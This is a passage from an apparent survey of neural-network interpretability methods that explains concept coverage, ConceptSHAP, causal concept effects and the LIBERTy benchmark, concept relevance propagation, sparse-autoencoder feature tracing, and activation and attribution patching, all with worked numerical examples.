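The completeness score is 1 if the concepts preserve all of the network's accuracy and 0 if they reduce its accuracy to chance. The name is confusing because in earlier sections completeness means that the scores for one prediction add up to the output minus the output at the baseline. This score is measured over a whole dataset and doesn't involve adding up attributions, so "coverage" is a clearer name. A set of concepts can have either property without the other. For example, integrated gradients on a dictionary's coefficients still add up correctly when the dictionary has poor coverage.

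Coverage can detect concepts that matter only in combination. The earlier model outputs 1 if exactly one of two features is present. If those features are concepts that each occur independently half the time, either one alone has a coverage of 0, but the two together have a coverage of 1. Yeh and colleagues point out that TCAV might miss both.

If coverage is too low, *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) suggests labelling more concepts. If coverage is high but the concepts make no sense to people, the network may rely on things that are hard to explain.

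High coverage, like a CAV's accuracy, doesn't show that the network uses the concepts. If every vertical bar in the data had been red, "red" would have had a coverage of 1 even for the network that ignored the colour of the bars, because the small network could have learned to turn "red" into the activation for a vertical bar. Coverage also compares the results with the correct labels instead of the network's own predictions, so it is a poor measure of whether the concepts explain the network's mistakes.

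*An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) notes that training the small network can take a long time. It also gives a shortcut for a single yes-or-no concept and a yes-or-no prediction, because the best strategy is then to guess the more common prediction for each value of the concept. If half the pictures are striped, and the network predicts "zebra" for 80% of those and 10% of the rest, these guesses match the network 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 85% of the time.

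### ConceptSHAP

ConceptSHAP divides the coverage among the concepts using Shapley values, with concepts in place of features and η in place of the model's output. For two concepts, the formula is

s1 = ½ · [η(1) − η(none)] + ½ · [η(1 and 2) − η(2)]

Suppose stripes alone have a coverage of 0.6, mane alone has 0.5 and the two together have 0.9. Stripes score ½ · 0.6 + ½ · (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.5, and mane scores ½ · 0.5 + ½ · (0.9 − 0.6) = 0.4. The scores add up to 0.9, the coverage of the pair. A per-class version computes coverage from that class's examples only, but it still doesn't explain a single prediction.

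Yeh and colleagues also learn the concepts by adjusting the directions to raise coverage. Extra terms keep each direction close to real patches and different from the other directions. In a test on artificial pictures with up to 15 shapes, only five shapes determined the labels. People who looked at examples of the learned concepts identified all five, compared with averages of 3.9 for PCA, 3.8 for k-means and 3.0 for ACE. Only eight people tested each method.

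Yeh and colleagues then learned four concepts from a film-review classifier that was 90% accurate. The concepts had a coverage of 0.97, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 89%. To check what the concepts do, they added five typical phrases for one concept to the end of every test review. Before the addition, the average output was 0.516, where 1 is positive.

| Concept | Typical words | ConceptSHAP | Average output with the phrases added |
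|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | worst, awful, waste | 0.280 | 0.103 |
| 2 | not, even, doesn't | 0.306 | 0.364 |
| 3 | like, love, character | 0.174 | 0.594 |
| 4 | excellent, perfect, wonderful | 0.141 | 0.678 |

Concept 1 moved the output by far the most, but concept 2 has the higher score. Yeh and colleagues suggest that concept 2 helps with mildly negative reviews that concept 1 misses. A concept can therefore be valuable for recovering the labels across a dataset without having the largest effect when someone changes the text. The four scores add up to 0.90 instead of 0.97, so the estimates or the printed figures must contain some error.

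### Giving the remainder its own score

*Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff, 2023) guarantees the older kind of completeness by also scoring whatever the concepts miss. Each concept is a subspace spanned by several directions. MCD clusters the activations at individual positions so that each cluster lies close to one subspace, then uses PCA to find directions that span it. Whatever the concepts miss lies in the orthogonal complement, which contains every direction perpendicular to all the concepts.

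The method applies to a layer followed only by averaging and a linear map. With weights w and constant b, the logit is

y = b + a1 · w + … + ak · w + a⊥ · w

where a1 to ak are the parts of the activation in the concept subspaces and a⊥ is the remainder. The sum is exact because the parts add up to the whole activation. It would be just as exact for badly chosen concepts, in which case most of the logit could come from the remainder.

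The split also has to be unique, which requires that no subspace overlap with the combined span of the others except at zero. Vielhaben and colleagues assume that no two subspaces overlap, but this isn't quite enough. For example, given three different lines in a plane that meet only at zero, any point in the plane can be written as a sum of points on them in many ways. A few small subspaces in a layer with 2,048 entries will usually meet the stronger condition.

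To measure coverage, Vielhaben and colleagues use the share of the squared length of w that lies within the concepts:

η = 1 − |w⊥|² / |w|²

Unlike Yeh and colleagues' version, this measure needs no labels or training, but it describes a class rather than a single prediction. Suppose w = (1, 1, 2), the concepts are the first two axes, and the activation is (2, 1, 1). The concepts contribute 2 and 1 to the logit and the remainder contributes 2, so the concepts account for 60% of the total. For an activation of (2, 1, 0), they account for all of it. The coverage is 1 − 4/6 = 0.33 for both activations because it doesn't depend on the activation.

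On a ResNet-50 with a newer training procedure, an average of 4.8 subspaces were needed to reach a coverage of 0.5, compared with 146.7 single PCA directions. Vielhaben and colleagues conclude that subspaces give more concise explanations. But the subspaces have 44.2 dimensions on average, so together they use roughly 210 directions, more than PCA does. A concept with 44 dimensions may also be hard to name, and it can raise the logit for one picture and lower it for another even when both contain the same amount of it.

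Five concepts reached a coverage of 0.89 on an older ResNet-50 but only 0.49 on the newer one. The same number of concepts can therefore give very different coverage, even for two networks with the same architecture.

### What a dictionary fails to reconstruct

The dictionaries in the previous section also leave an error e, the activation minus its reconstruction. A linear head with weights w adds e · w to the logit, and the concept scores don't include this amount.

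A small reconstruction error can have a large effect on the logit. Suppose the activation is (3, 0.3), the dictionary contains only the direction (1, 0), and the weights are (1, 10). The error is about 10% of the activation's length, but it contributes 3 of the logit's 6 units. With weights of (1, 0), the same error would contribute nothing. The usual measure of reconstruction is the same in both cases because it doesn't depend on the weights.

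If the upper part g is nonlinear, the effect of the reconstruction error on one prediction is g(a) minus g of the reconstruction. Computing this takes only two runs of g, so it makes sense to report it beside the concept scores, much as attribution graphs for language models include error terms. The FaCT network passes only the reconstruction to its later layers, so the error cannot affect its predictions.

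### The effect of changing a concept

Even if concepts account for the whole logit, their scores may not predict what would happen if the concept changed. Goyal, Shalit and Kim proposed a measure of this in 2019, the causal concept effect. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, write it as

CaCE = E[f(X) | do(C = c′)] − E[f(X) | do(C = c)]

E is the average, and do(C = c′) means setting the concept to c′ rather than selecting examples that already have that value. Everything that depends on the concept then changes with it. The individual version (ICaCE) makes the same comparison for one example and keeps all unrelated circumstances fixed.

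Scores based on directions can differ from this effect when concepts are correlated. Suppose a model predicts violence at work from interviews with nurses, but uses only whether the nurse works in the emergency department. Gender and race influence both a nurse's licence and their department, but the licence does not influence the department.

If nurses with an advanced licence work in that department more often than other nurses do, a CAV for the licence may point partly toward the department, just as a CAV can pick up brightness when the concept pictures are brighter. The licence would then get a positive score, even though changing it would not affect the output.

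A direction that represents a concept perfectly can also miss an effect. Suppose making the nurse male instead of female raises the chance of working in the emergency department from 0.3 to 0.5. The causal effect of gender on the output is 0.2, even though the model doesn't use gender. A direction that changes only gender in the activation would score 0, because the score measures only the direct use of a concept, while the causal effect includes everything that follows from changing it.

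### From CEBaB to LIBERTy

Measuring these effects requires pairing each text with a version that shows how it would read if one concept were different. CEBaB, which Abraham and colleagues introduced in 2022, used restaurant reviews that people had rewritten to change one of four concepts. The resulting change in the model's output served as the reference for testing explanations. According to Toker and colleagues, many popular methods did no better on CEBaB than a simple baseline that compared reviews with matching concepts.

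Toker and colleagues object that the reviews are short and that an edited review only approximates what the writer would have said. In LIBERTy, they instead define in advance how every concept arises. Each of its three datasets has a causal graph, with an equation for each concept. In the interviews with nurses, for example, the department is

D = 0.5 · gender + 0.4 · race + 0.4 + noise, rounded to a whole number from 0 to 3

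They build each pair of texts as follows:

1. Draw values for the concepts in order, along with random noise for each equation.
2. Draw a persona, which supplies personal details, and a template, which supplies the structure of the text.
3. Have GPT-4o write the text from these ingredients, with random sampling turned off.
4. Change one concept, keep the noise, persona and template, and recompute every concept that depends on it.
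5. Have GPT-4o write the second text from the new values.

For a male nurse (gender 1) with race code 0, noise of 0.7 gives 1.6, which rounds to 2, the psychiatric department. Changing his gender to female (0) gives 1.1, which rounds to 1, intensive care. The second interview therefore differs in both gender and department. One of the published examples shows these same two changes.

The other datasets contain medical forum posts and personal statements from job applicants. Each dataset has between 932 and 1,317 pairs, and the texts average just over 300 words. People who checked a sample found 94% of the intended concept values in the texts, but only 85% in the personal statements. The reference effects for that dataset are probably less reliable, because some changes barely appear in the text.

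### What LIBERTy found

Toker and colleagues compared eight explanation methods on five models. They trained DeBERTa-v3, T5 and a small Qwen-2.5 on the datasets, and used Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o without further training. Seven of the methods can explain single predictions. The table gives averages over the models and datasets. Error distance combines three measures of how far an estimate is from the reference effect. Order-faithfulness measures how often a method correctly identifies which of two concept changes has the larger effect.

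| Method | How it estimates the effect | Error distance (lower is better) | Order-faithfulness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT Match | Finds similar texts with the new concept value, using a DeBERTa trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| ConVecs | Finds texts with similar predicted probabilities for all concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Approx | Finds texts with the same predicted values for the other concepts | 0.45 | 0.69 |
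| ST Match | Finds similar texts, using a general sentence model | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| PT Match | Finds similar texts, using a DeBERTa not trained on the task | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Counterfactual generation | Has Gemini-1.5-Pro rewrite the text | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| LEACE | Deletes what a linear classifier could read about the concept from the activation | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The LEACE results cover only three models and the medical dataset. FT Match did best overall, but it has an advantage when explaining DeBERTa, which is closely related to the model it uses to find similar texts. Its order-faithfulness was 0.88 on DeBERTa but only 0.70 on GPT-4o, just ahead of ConVecs at 0.68.

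Rewriting had been the best method on CEBaB. Toker and colleagues suggest that people and language models edit short reviews in similar ways, so the earlier test partly measured that similarity. This is plausible, but Gemini also had no access to LIBERTy's invented equations. Without information about how strongly gender influences the department, it could get the effect of gender wrong even if it had perfect information about the explained model.

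The reference effects depend on the graph as well as on the explained model. Toker and colleagues argue that the graph doesn't have to match the real world, because the effects describe the model. But the model that uses only the department has a gender effect of 0.2 if gender influences the department in the graph, and 0 if it doesn't. A user with a different view of the world would therefore need different reference effects for the same model.

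The eighth method is ConceptSHAP with CAVs as its concept directions. Toker and colleagues treat TCAV and ConceptSHAP as primarily global methods, so they tested this combination only on how well it ranks concepts across a dataset. The published averages cover three models for ConceptSHAP and five for most other methods, so the table below uses only the three models they have in common. It gives the share of concept pairs ranked in the right order.

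| Method | Workplace violence | Disease | Job applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT Match | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| ConVecs | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Counterfactual generation | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| ConceptSHAP with CAVs | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.46 |

A random ranking would get about half the pairs right, so ConceptSHAP did worse than guessing on all three datasets. This is strong evidence against using it to predict the effects of interventions, but weaker evidence against using it to measure coverage, its original purpose. Poor CAVs may explain part of the result.

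The benchmark doesn't support using either method on single predictions. A high TCAV score for "qualified" applicants describes a tendency across the class and doesn't show that the concept affected a particular applicant's result. Toker and colleagues also didn't test local concept scores such as ICS or integrated gradients on dictionary coefficients, so it is unclear how well those would match the individual effects.

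LIBERTy can also measure how strongly a model responds to each concept. Toker and colleagues report that GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 respond less to demographic concepts and suspect safety training is the cause, but the full results are less clear. In the workplace violence dataset, GPT-4o's response to race was 0.72, higher than the 0.48 built into the data. Llama-3.1 responded weakly to all seven concepts in that dataset, between 0.21 and 0.23, so its low response to demographics may have nothing to do with safety training.

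### Sets of concepts that guarantee a prediction

*OPTIMUS-Prime* (Hoarau, Zhu and Nguyen, 2026) looks for a set of concepts that is enough to fix the prediction, instead of scoring every concept. The prediction must stay the same whatever values the other concepts take, and removing any concept from the set must break this guarantee. Logicians call such a set a prime implicant.

The method needs a linear last layer whose inputs lie between 0 and 1. For each rival class, let Δi be concept i's weight for the predicted class minus its weight for the rival, and let δ be the same difference between the constants. If we fix the concepts in a set S at their actual values, the smallest possible lead over the rival is

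lead(S) = δ + Σ Δi · xi over i in S + Σ min(0, Δi) over i not in S

S is sufficient if this lead is positive for every rival. Suppose "horse" is the only rival to "zebra", δ is 0, and the weight differences are 2 for stripes, 2 for mane and −3 for saddle. The picture shows stripes and a mane but no saddle, so the concept values are (1, 1, 0).

| Concepts fixed at their actual values | Smallest possible lead | Sufficient? |
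|---|---|---|
| Stripes | −1 | No |
| Mane | −1 | No |
| Saddle (absent) | 0 | No |
| Stripes, mane | 1 | Yes |
| Stripes, saddle | 2 | Yes |
| Mane, saddle | 2 | Yes |

Any two of the three concepts form a minimal sufficient set. The contributions to the lead are (2, 2, 0), so a list of scores would give the saddle 0, even though its absence can help guarantee the prediction. But a user who sees only the set of stripes and saddle might conclude that the mane is irrelevant. The set also doesn't show how much each concept contributes, or whether the prediction would stay the same if one of them changed. Removing the stripes reduces the lead from 4 to 2, and the model still predicts "zebra".

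To find a set, Hoarau and colleagues start with all the concepts and remove them one at a time, as long as the guarantee holds. The result depends on the order of removal. A heat map made with DeepLIFT or integrated gradients then shows which pixels activate the remaining concepts.

The test used a classifier of cats, dogs and birds and treated each of the 512 neurons in one layer as a concept. The average set contained 354 neurons with the most careful removal rule, 372 with a faster one and 434 when neurons were removed in index order. Even the smallest average is 69% of the layer, which is too many neurons for a person to inspect.

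The sets are probably so large because the guarantee has to hold even when all the other neurons take their worst values at once, a combination that real pictures may never produce. Limiting the neurons to combinations found in real pictures would probably give smaller sets, but the guarantee would then cover only pictures like those.

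## Tracing a concept score to the image and to earlier concepts

Running an attribution method a second time can show two things that a high score for "stripes" doesn't: which pixels the network treated as stripes, and which simpler patterns it combined to detect them. The second run explains the concept instead of the logit, by scoring either the pixels or the concepts of an earlier layer.

### Concept relevance propagation

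Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, build on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes shares of the logit backward through the network. They treat each channel of a convolutional layer, meaning one feature map, as a concept. Concept relevance propagation (CRP) then makes a heat map for each concept:

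1. Start with the logit of one class and pass its relevance back to the chosen layer.
2. Keep the relevance of one channel and set the relevance of all the others to zero.
3. Pass the remaining relevance back to the pixels by the usual rules.

If unit i sends the amount zij to unit j, and zj is the sum of everything j receives, then j passes this much relevance back to i:

Ri←j = (zij / zj) · mj · Rj, where mj is 1 if j belongs to the chosen channel and 0 otherwise

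Suppose a picture of a zebra has two regions, the flank x1 and the neck x2, both with the value 1. The "stripes" channel computes 2·x1 + x2 = 3, the "mane" channel computes 2·x2 = 2, and the logit is their sum.

| Map | Flank | Neck | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| CRP for "stripes" | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| CRP for "mane" | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The LRP map gives the neck the most relevance but doesn't show that two concepts contributed to it. The CRP maps separate the two concepts. As long as the rules pass on all the relevance, the relevance in each map adds up to that concept's contribution to the logit.

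The backward pass can also stop at an earlier layer. The relevance that reaches each channel there shows how much the chosen concept depends on that channel. When a VGG-16 network processed a picture of a bee-eater, a channel that Achtibat and colleagues call "animal on branch" depended on channels for horizontal pieces of wood and colourful feathers.

To find out what a channel stands for, people usually look at the pictures that activate it most. Achtibat and colleagues instead pick the pictures where it receives the most relevance, because an active channel may be irrelevant to the class or count against it. In one example, several channels responded to buttons and keys. For a remote control, the channels for round buttons had positive relevance and the one for rectangular keys had negative relevance. For a laptop, the signs were almost reversed. Judged by their activations alone, these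 channels would have seemed redundant.

CRP also helped find a shortcut. In a picture of a safe, several of the relevant channels responded to a watermark. One of them was also relevant for whistles, mops and can openers, because many pictures of these objects had similar watermarks. But the same channel helped the network recognise a puma's whiskers and a spider's web, so deleting it could harm legitimate predictions. Achtibat and colleagues set the 20 most relevant watermark channels to zero, one after another. They concluded that the watermark helped the network recognise the safe but wasn't decisive. This test is stronger evidence than the map alone, because it measures what happens without those channels.

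### The border study

Achtibat and colleagues also trained two classifiers, one of which had learned to use a thick black border around the picture. They showed people explanations for pictures with the border and asked whether the border had affected the prediction. They recruited a separate group of 25 people online for each explanation method.

| Explanation | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it didn't |
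|---|---|---|
| CRP with example pictures | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

Guessing would give 50% in both columns. People who saw integrated gradients did no better than chance on pictures where the border didn't matter, yet they reported the highest confidence of any group, about 77%. CRP had the best results but the lowest ratings for clarity.

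The CRP group also saw example pictures for each concept, so the study can't separate the effect of the heat maps from that of the examples. Participants knew which artefact to look for, and an unexpected one would probably be harder to notice.

### Where a concept is active and where it came from

A simpler way to locate a concept is to enlarge its activation map to the size of the image, as De Santis and colleagues do in one part of Visual-TCAV. This assumes that the activation at each position describes the same part of the image. The assumption is reasonable in the early layers of a convolutional network, where each position depends only on a small patch. In a vision transformer, however, even the first attention layer can mix information from distant patches. If the token for a patch of floor takes 90% of its new value from a patch showing spilled pills, the enlarged map may show a "pills"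 concept on the floor.

Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, found a similar case in CLIP ViT-L/14, a transformer that encodes images. They trained an SAE on each layer. One feature, which they call "Despair", was most active on a patch of background floor. When they traced this activation back to the image with AttnLRP, the resulting map highlighted spilled pills elsewhere in the picture.

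Han and colleagues then inspected the first 100 features of each layer for mismatches between the most active patches and the attribution map. Before layer 9, mismatches were rare and involved only the class token, which has no position in the image. At layer 22, about 14% of the features had a mismatch. This figure is rough because people judged the mismatches by eye, and their judgments depend on the attribution map being right.

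An insertion test, which adds image patches back and tracks the feature's activation, gives some support to the maps. Han and colleagues found that adding patches in order of attribution restored the activation faster than adding them in order of how active the feature was at each patch. AttnLRP did best, ahead of integrated gradients, KernelSHAP and plain gradients. But the test doesn't check what a feature means. Han and colleagues say "Despair" requires both spilled pills and a frowning face, and they could test this by covering the face and measuring the activation again.

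Unlike CRP maps, these maps explain a concept's activation whether or not the class logit depends on it. For the St Bernard on grass, such a map for the "grass" concept would highlight the grass, while the CRP map for "St Bernard" through the same concept would be nearly blank.

### Labelling an activation by its pixels

In *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, Kim and colleagues extend this approach to convolutional networks. They take the vector of all the channels at one position and label it with a map of the pixels that produced it, which they call its instance-specific effective receptive field. For transformers they use AttnLRP. For convolutional networks they work out how much each position in the layer below contributed. If v is the vector and c is the part of it that came from one lower position, that position's share is

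share = (c · v) / |v|²

The shares add up to 1 because the parts add up to v. For example, if two positions contribute (3, 0) and (0, 1), then v is (3, 1) and the shares are 0.9 and 0.1. The map for v is 0.9 times the first position's map plus 0.1 times the second's. Repeating this from the first layer upward gives a pixel map for every position in the network.

The maps can suggest a meaning that isn't clear from the most active patches. One CLIP feature was most active on patches that seemed unrelated to each other. Its maps highlighted three round objects in one picture, two dogs and a person in another, and the digit 3 on a ball in a third, so Kim and colleagues labelled it "three". Pictures of two or four objects would be a better test of whether the feature depends on number.

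The fine detail of these maps is less reliable than the general location they show. Kim and colleagues combined the maps into class heat maps for 752 images and tested them with muFidelity, removing 200 random pixels at a time. Full-resolution maps had a correlation of 0.069 on VGG16 and 0.082 on ResNet50. Maps of 28 × 28 cells reached 0.206 and 0.142, the best of all the methods tested. These correlations are still low, but a high one is hard to achieve because removing so few pixels barely changes the logit.

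### Scores between concepts of different layers

Kim and colleagues also score how much each concept in one layer contributes to a concept in a later one:

1. Learn a dictionary for each layer with eight times as many concepts as the layer has channels. They use a version of k-means that repeatedly splits clusters in two.
2. Write the earlier layer's activations as weighted sums of its concepts, and run the layers in between on these sums.
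3. Measure how closely the result aligns with the later concept.
4. Attribute this alignment to the earlier concepts' coefficients, and add up each concept's scores over all positions.

The alignment in step 3 is

S = Σi ui · cos(xi, v)

where xi is the resulting activation at position i, v is the direction of the later concept and ui is the amount of that concept at the position.

To choose an attribution method for step 4, they tested several on six layers of ResNet50 with 100 ImageNet images. They removed the earlier concepts in order of score and measured the best alignment with the later concept at any position, then ran the test in reverse by adding concepts. Integrated gradients produced the steepest fall in alignment during removal and the steepest rise during insertion, ahead of gradient × input, DeepLIFT, LRP and SHAP. During insertion, the alignment sometimes rose above its value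 with all the concepts present, then fell as they added concepts with negative scores. The negative scores therefore seem to identify concepts that reduce alignment with the later one.

The scores describe a network that runs on approximate activations. Kim and colleagues' reconstruction error was between 37% and 69% of the activation's length in the eight layers for which they report it. They chose k-means partly because SAEs did worse, but in six of those layers the SAE error was above 100%, so replacing every activation with zeros would have been more accurate. Those SAEs evidently fitted the layers badly, so the comparison is weak evidence about SAEs in general.

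The cosine can also hide redundant causes. Suppose two earlier concepts each add (1, 0) to an activation, and the later concept has the direction (1, 0). The cosine is 1 whether one or both are present, so removing just one doesn't change the score, as with the running function. *Decompose the model* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of this work, used a dot product, which would fall from 2 to 1. The newer version uses the cosine so that differences in activation size don't distort the scores.

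Drawing the strongest scores as arrows produces a graph of the route from simple concepts to the class. In one case, ResNet50 classified a tiger cat as a boxer dog. The graph showed one route from the lower part of the picture through "striped feline" concepts to "tiger cat", and another from the upper part to "boxer". Kim and colleagues describe such graphs as plausible explanations and don't claim to have formally identified causes. Removing the "boxer" concepts and running the classifier again would test this explanation.

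### SuperActivators

The methods above use the same concept direction for every image. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (Goldberg, Stein and colleagues, 2025) instead makes a new target for each input from the tokens where the concept is strongest.

Goldberg and colleagues start by scoring each token with the dot product of its activation and the concept vector. These scores are noisy. On OpenSurfaces, a dataset of labelled surfaces, only about 40% of the tokens that lay on a concept scored above the 98th percentile of tokens from pictures without it, even at the best layer. Yet most pictures of a concept had at least one token that clearly stood out. They call these tokens SuperActivators.

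They explain the pattern with a simplified attention head that both reads and writes along the concept's direction. If si is the concept score of token i, the head changes it to

si + λ · Σj αij · sj, where αij is the softmax over j of γ · si · sj

Here λ and γ are positive constants. Suppose both are 1, and the input has 98 tokens with a score of 0, one with a score of 1 and one with a score of 2. After one step the scores are 0.03, 1.16 and 2.73. The lower gap has grown from 1 to 1.13 and the upper gap from 1 to 1.57. The upper gap grows more because the token with a score of 2 gives about 34% of its attention to itself, while the token with a score of 1 gives it only about 7%. Over many steps, the ratios between the strong tokens' scores would approach 1, but the noise and limited depth of real networks delay this.

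The strongest tokens are good evidence that a concept is present. For Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct on COCO photographs, a detector that used only SuperActivators had an F1 score of 0.83, compared with 0.69 for asking the model directly and 0.67 for averaging over all tokens. On PERSUADE, a collection of essays, it scored 0.64, compared with 0.55 for the best alternative. Detection usually worked best when the threshold admitted only the top 5 to 10% of the tokens that lay on the concept.

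A strongly activated token can be far from the evidence that produced its activation, as with "Despair", so Goldberg and colleagues use an attribution method to find the evidence instead of relying on the SuperActivators' positions. They average the activations of an input's SuperActivators, and the method explains the average cosine similarity between the input's tokens and this averaged vector.

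They tested nine attribution methods, including LIME, SHAP, RISE, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM. With the global concept vector as the target, the maps' F1 scores against human outlines were between 0.35 and 0.49 on COCO and between 0.25 and 0.40 on PERSUADE. The local target matched or improved the F1 score for every method on both datasets. It also had better insertion and deletion scores throughout:

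| Dataset | Insertion with the local target (higher is better) | Deletion with the local target (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| COCO | 0.430 to 0.443 | 0.003 to 0.006 |
| PERSUADE | 0.122 to 0.221 | 0.010 to 0.020 |

Part of the insertion advantage may come from the target. An average of the picture's own tokens tends to resemble that picture more than a general concept vector does, which raises the similarity the test measures. But this wouldn't explain the lower deletion scores.

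Comparing the maps with human outlines can also penalise a faithful map. If a model detects a person partly from the kitchen around them, a faithful map should include some of the kitchen, but this would lower its F1 score. The test covers only inputs that contain the concept and at least one SuperActivator. Because the maps target a concept rather than a class logit, even a perfect map wouldn't show whether the concept affected the prediction.

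### Old faults in the second attribution

Tracing a concept back to pixels has the same problems as pixel attribution. If the activation of a "stripes" concept saturates, as the running function does, its gradient map is blank even though the concept is fully active. CRP can fail one step earlier: if the logit is saturated with respect to "stripes", the basic LRP rule may give the concept no relevance, leaving none to pass back to the pixels.

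CRP can also use the LRP rules that favour positive contributions. Sixt and colleagues found that, under these rules, the fine detail of a map barely depends on where the relevance starts. Two concepts that are active in the same place could therefore get almost the same map, even if one responds to colour and the other to shape.

The choice of baseline matters here too. Hoarau and colleagues trace their sufficient sets of concepts back to the image with integrated gradients or DeepLIFT, using a black image as the baseline. With integrated gradients, a zebra's black stripes get a score of zero, so a map of the "stripes" concept can highlight only the white ones.

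These maps also leave out absent concepts. In the earlier example, stripes and the absence of a saddle were enough to guarantee "zebra". If the "saddle" concept is 0 for both the photograph and the black image, its pixel scores add up to zero, and the map doesn't show that its absence mattered. Holding those two concept values fixed guarantees "zebra", but holding the highlighted pixels fixed doesn't, because changing the rest of the picture could change the concept values.

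For transformers, the user also has to combine each token's scores into one. Kim and colleagues give an example with two tokens whose scores are (1, −1) and (0.4, 0.4). Adding the scores gives 0 and 0.8, so the second token ranks higher. Adding their absolute values gives 2 and 0.8, which reverses the order. For their own transformer maps, they use the length of each token's score vector, which gives 1.41 and 0.57, so the first token again ranks higher.

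## Scoring learned features in language models

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can learn a concept dictionary for both image classifiers and language models. In a language model, it turns the activation at each token into a few active features, such as "plural noun" or "start of a relative clause". To explain one prediction, we score how much each feature at each token contributed to the model's prediction of the next word. Most of the formulas are the same as those used for pixels, but language model researchers usually take the baseline from a second prompt and use different names for the methods.

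### Activation patching

Suppose a model reads "The teacher" and prefers "is" to "are" as the next word. A contrasting prompt, "The teachers", differs only in number. Activation patching runs the model on the first prompt, called the clean prompt, but replaces one activation a with its value a′ from the contrasting prompt. The score is the resulting change in some output m:

effect = m(clean prompt with a replaced by a′) − m(clean prompt)

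Here m could be the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". A large positive effect means that the activation had been making the model favor "is".

This is occlusion with a carefully chosen baseline. A feature that responds to schools has nearly the same value in both prompts and scores about zero, so the high scores go to features that respond to grammatical number. The choice of contrast therefore determines what the scores explain, and comparing "The teacher" with "The river" would give high scores to different features.

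Like occlusion, activation patching has trouble with redundant causes. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, note that later parts of a model may compensate for a patched activation, which makes it look less important than it was. Activation patching also needs a separate run for every activation, and on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations to patch.

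### Attribution patching

Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once from the gradient on the clean prompt:

estimate = (a′ − a) · ∂m/∂a

The estimate takes two forward passes, one for each prompt, and one backward pass. Apart from the sign, it equals gradient times input with the contrasting prompt as the baseline. It extrapolates linearly from a to a′ using the gradient at a, so it fails when the output is saturated.

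Suppose two SAE features have values u1 and u2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the contrasting one, and the output is min(1, u1 + u2). The table lists the first feature's scores. Integrated gradients appears twice because we can move the first feature alone or both features together.

| (u1, u2) on the clean prompt | Activation patching | Attribution patching | Integrated gradients, u1 alone | Integrated gradients, both together |
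|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.3) | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| (1, 0.5) | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.67 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

In the second row, attribution patching misses a real effect because the slope at the clean values is zero. Integrated gradients with u1 moving alone gives the exact answer because of completeness. Moving all the features together takes less computation when there are thousands, but it no longer estimates the effect of patching just one.

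In the third row, attribution patching and activation patching both give zero to a feature that helped produce the output. Researchers usually test the estimates below by comparing them with activation patching, but this comparison can't show whether activation patching itself missed a redundant cause.

### AtP*

Kramár and colleagues found that attribution patching tends to miss two kinds of important activation, and their method, AtP*, includes a fix for each.

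The first kind involves attention. An attention head compares a query vector from one token with key vectors from the others, and a softmax turns the results into attention weights. If only one key changes, its weight is a sigmoid of the product of query and key. If the contrasting prompt lowers the sigmoid's input from 6 to −2, the weight falls from 0.998 to 0.12, a change of −0.88. But the slope at 6 is about 0.0025, so the linear estimate of the change is −0.02.

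AtP* computes the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network:

estimate = Σ (new weight − old weight) · ∂m/∂weight

For all queries and keys together, this adds less computation than two forward passes.

The second kind of miss comes from cancellation. An activation can affect the output both directly and through later layers, and the two effects may have opposite signs. For one neuron that attribution patching had badly underestimated, the direct effect was 12.2 times the total effect. If the total is 1, the direct effect could be 12.2 and the indirect effect −11.2. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 9% would then reduce the score to about zero.

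To prevent this, AtP* repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. When it blocks the layer that carries the indirect effect, the direct effect of 12.2 remains, so the average can't be zero.

Kramár and colleagues tested the methods on Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. In one prompt pair, the model had to name the country Barcelona is in, with Beijing as the contrast. They sorted the activations by estimated effect, patched them from the top down, and counted how many runs it took to find those with the largest real effects. Attribution patching outperformed alternatives such as patching random subsets, and AtP* improved on it. For attention activations in one of these tests, most of the improvement came from recomputing the attention weights.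 Correcting for cancellation helped less when they averaged over many prompt pairs, because the cancellations tend to be specific to one pair.

These tests measure how well the estimates rank activations. Kramár and colleagues say they present no evidence on how close the estimated effects are to the real ones, because they expect users to patch the top candidates anyway. Patching the top candidates catches inflated scores but not activations that the ranking missed. To check for missed activations, the researchers patch random subsets of the low-ranked ones and calculate an upper bound on the largest effect that could remain among them.

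### Sparse feature circuits

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, score SAE features in place of neurons and attention heads. They trained SAEs throughout Pythia-70M, a small model with six layers. The SAEs cover the outputs of the attention layers, the outputs of the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs, which process each token separately) and the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Each SAE writes an activation x as

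x = f1·v1 + … + fk·vk + b + ε

where the f's are the feature values, the v's are their directions, b is a constant vector and ε is the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct. The score of a feature is

score = (f′ − f) · average of ∂m/∂f at ten points between f′ and f

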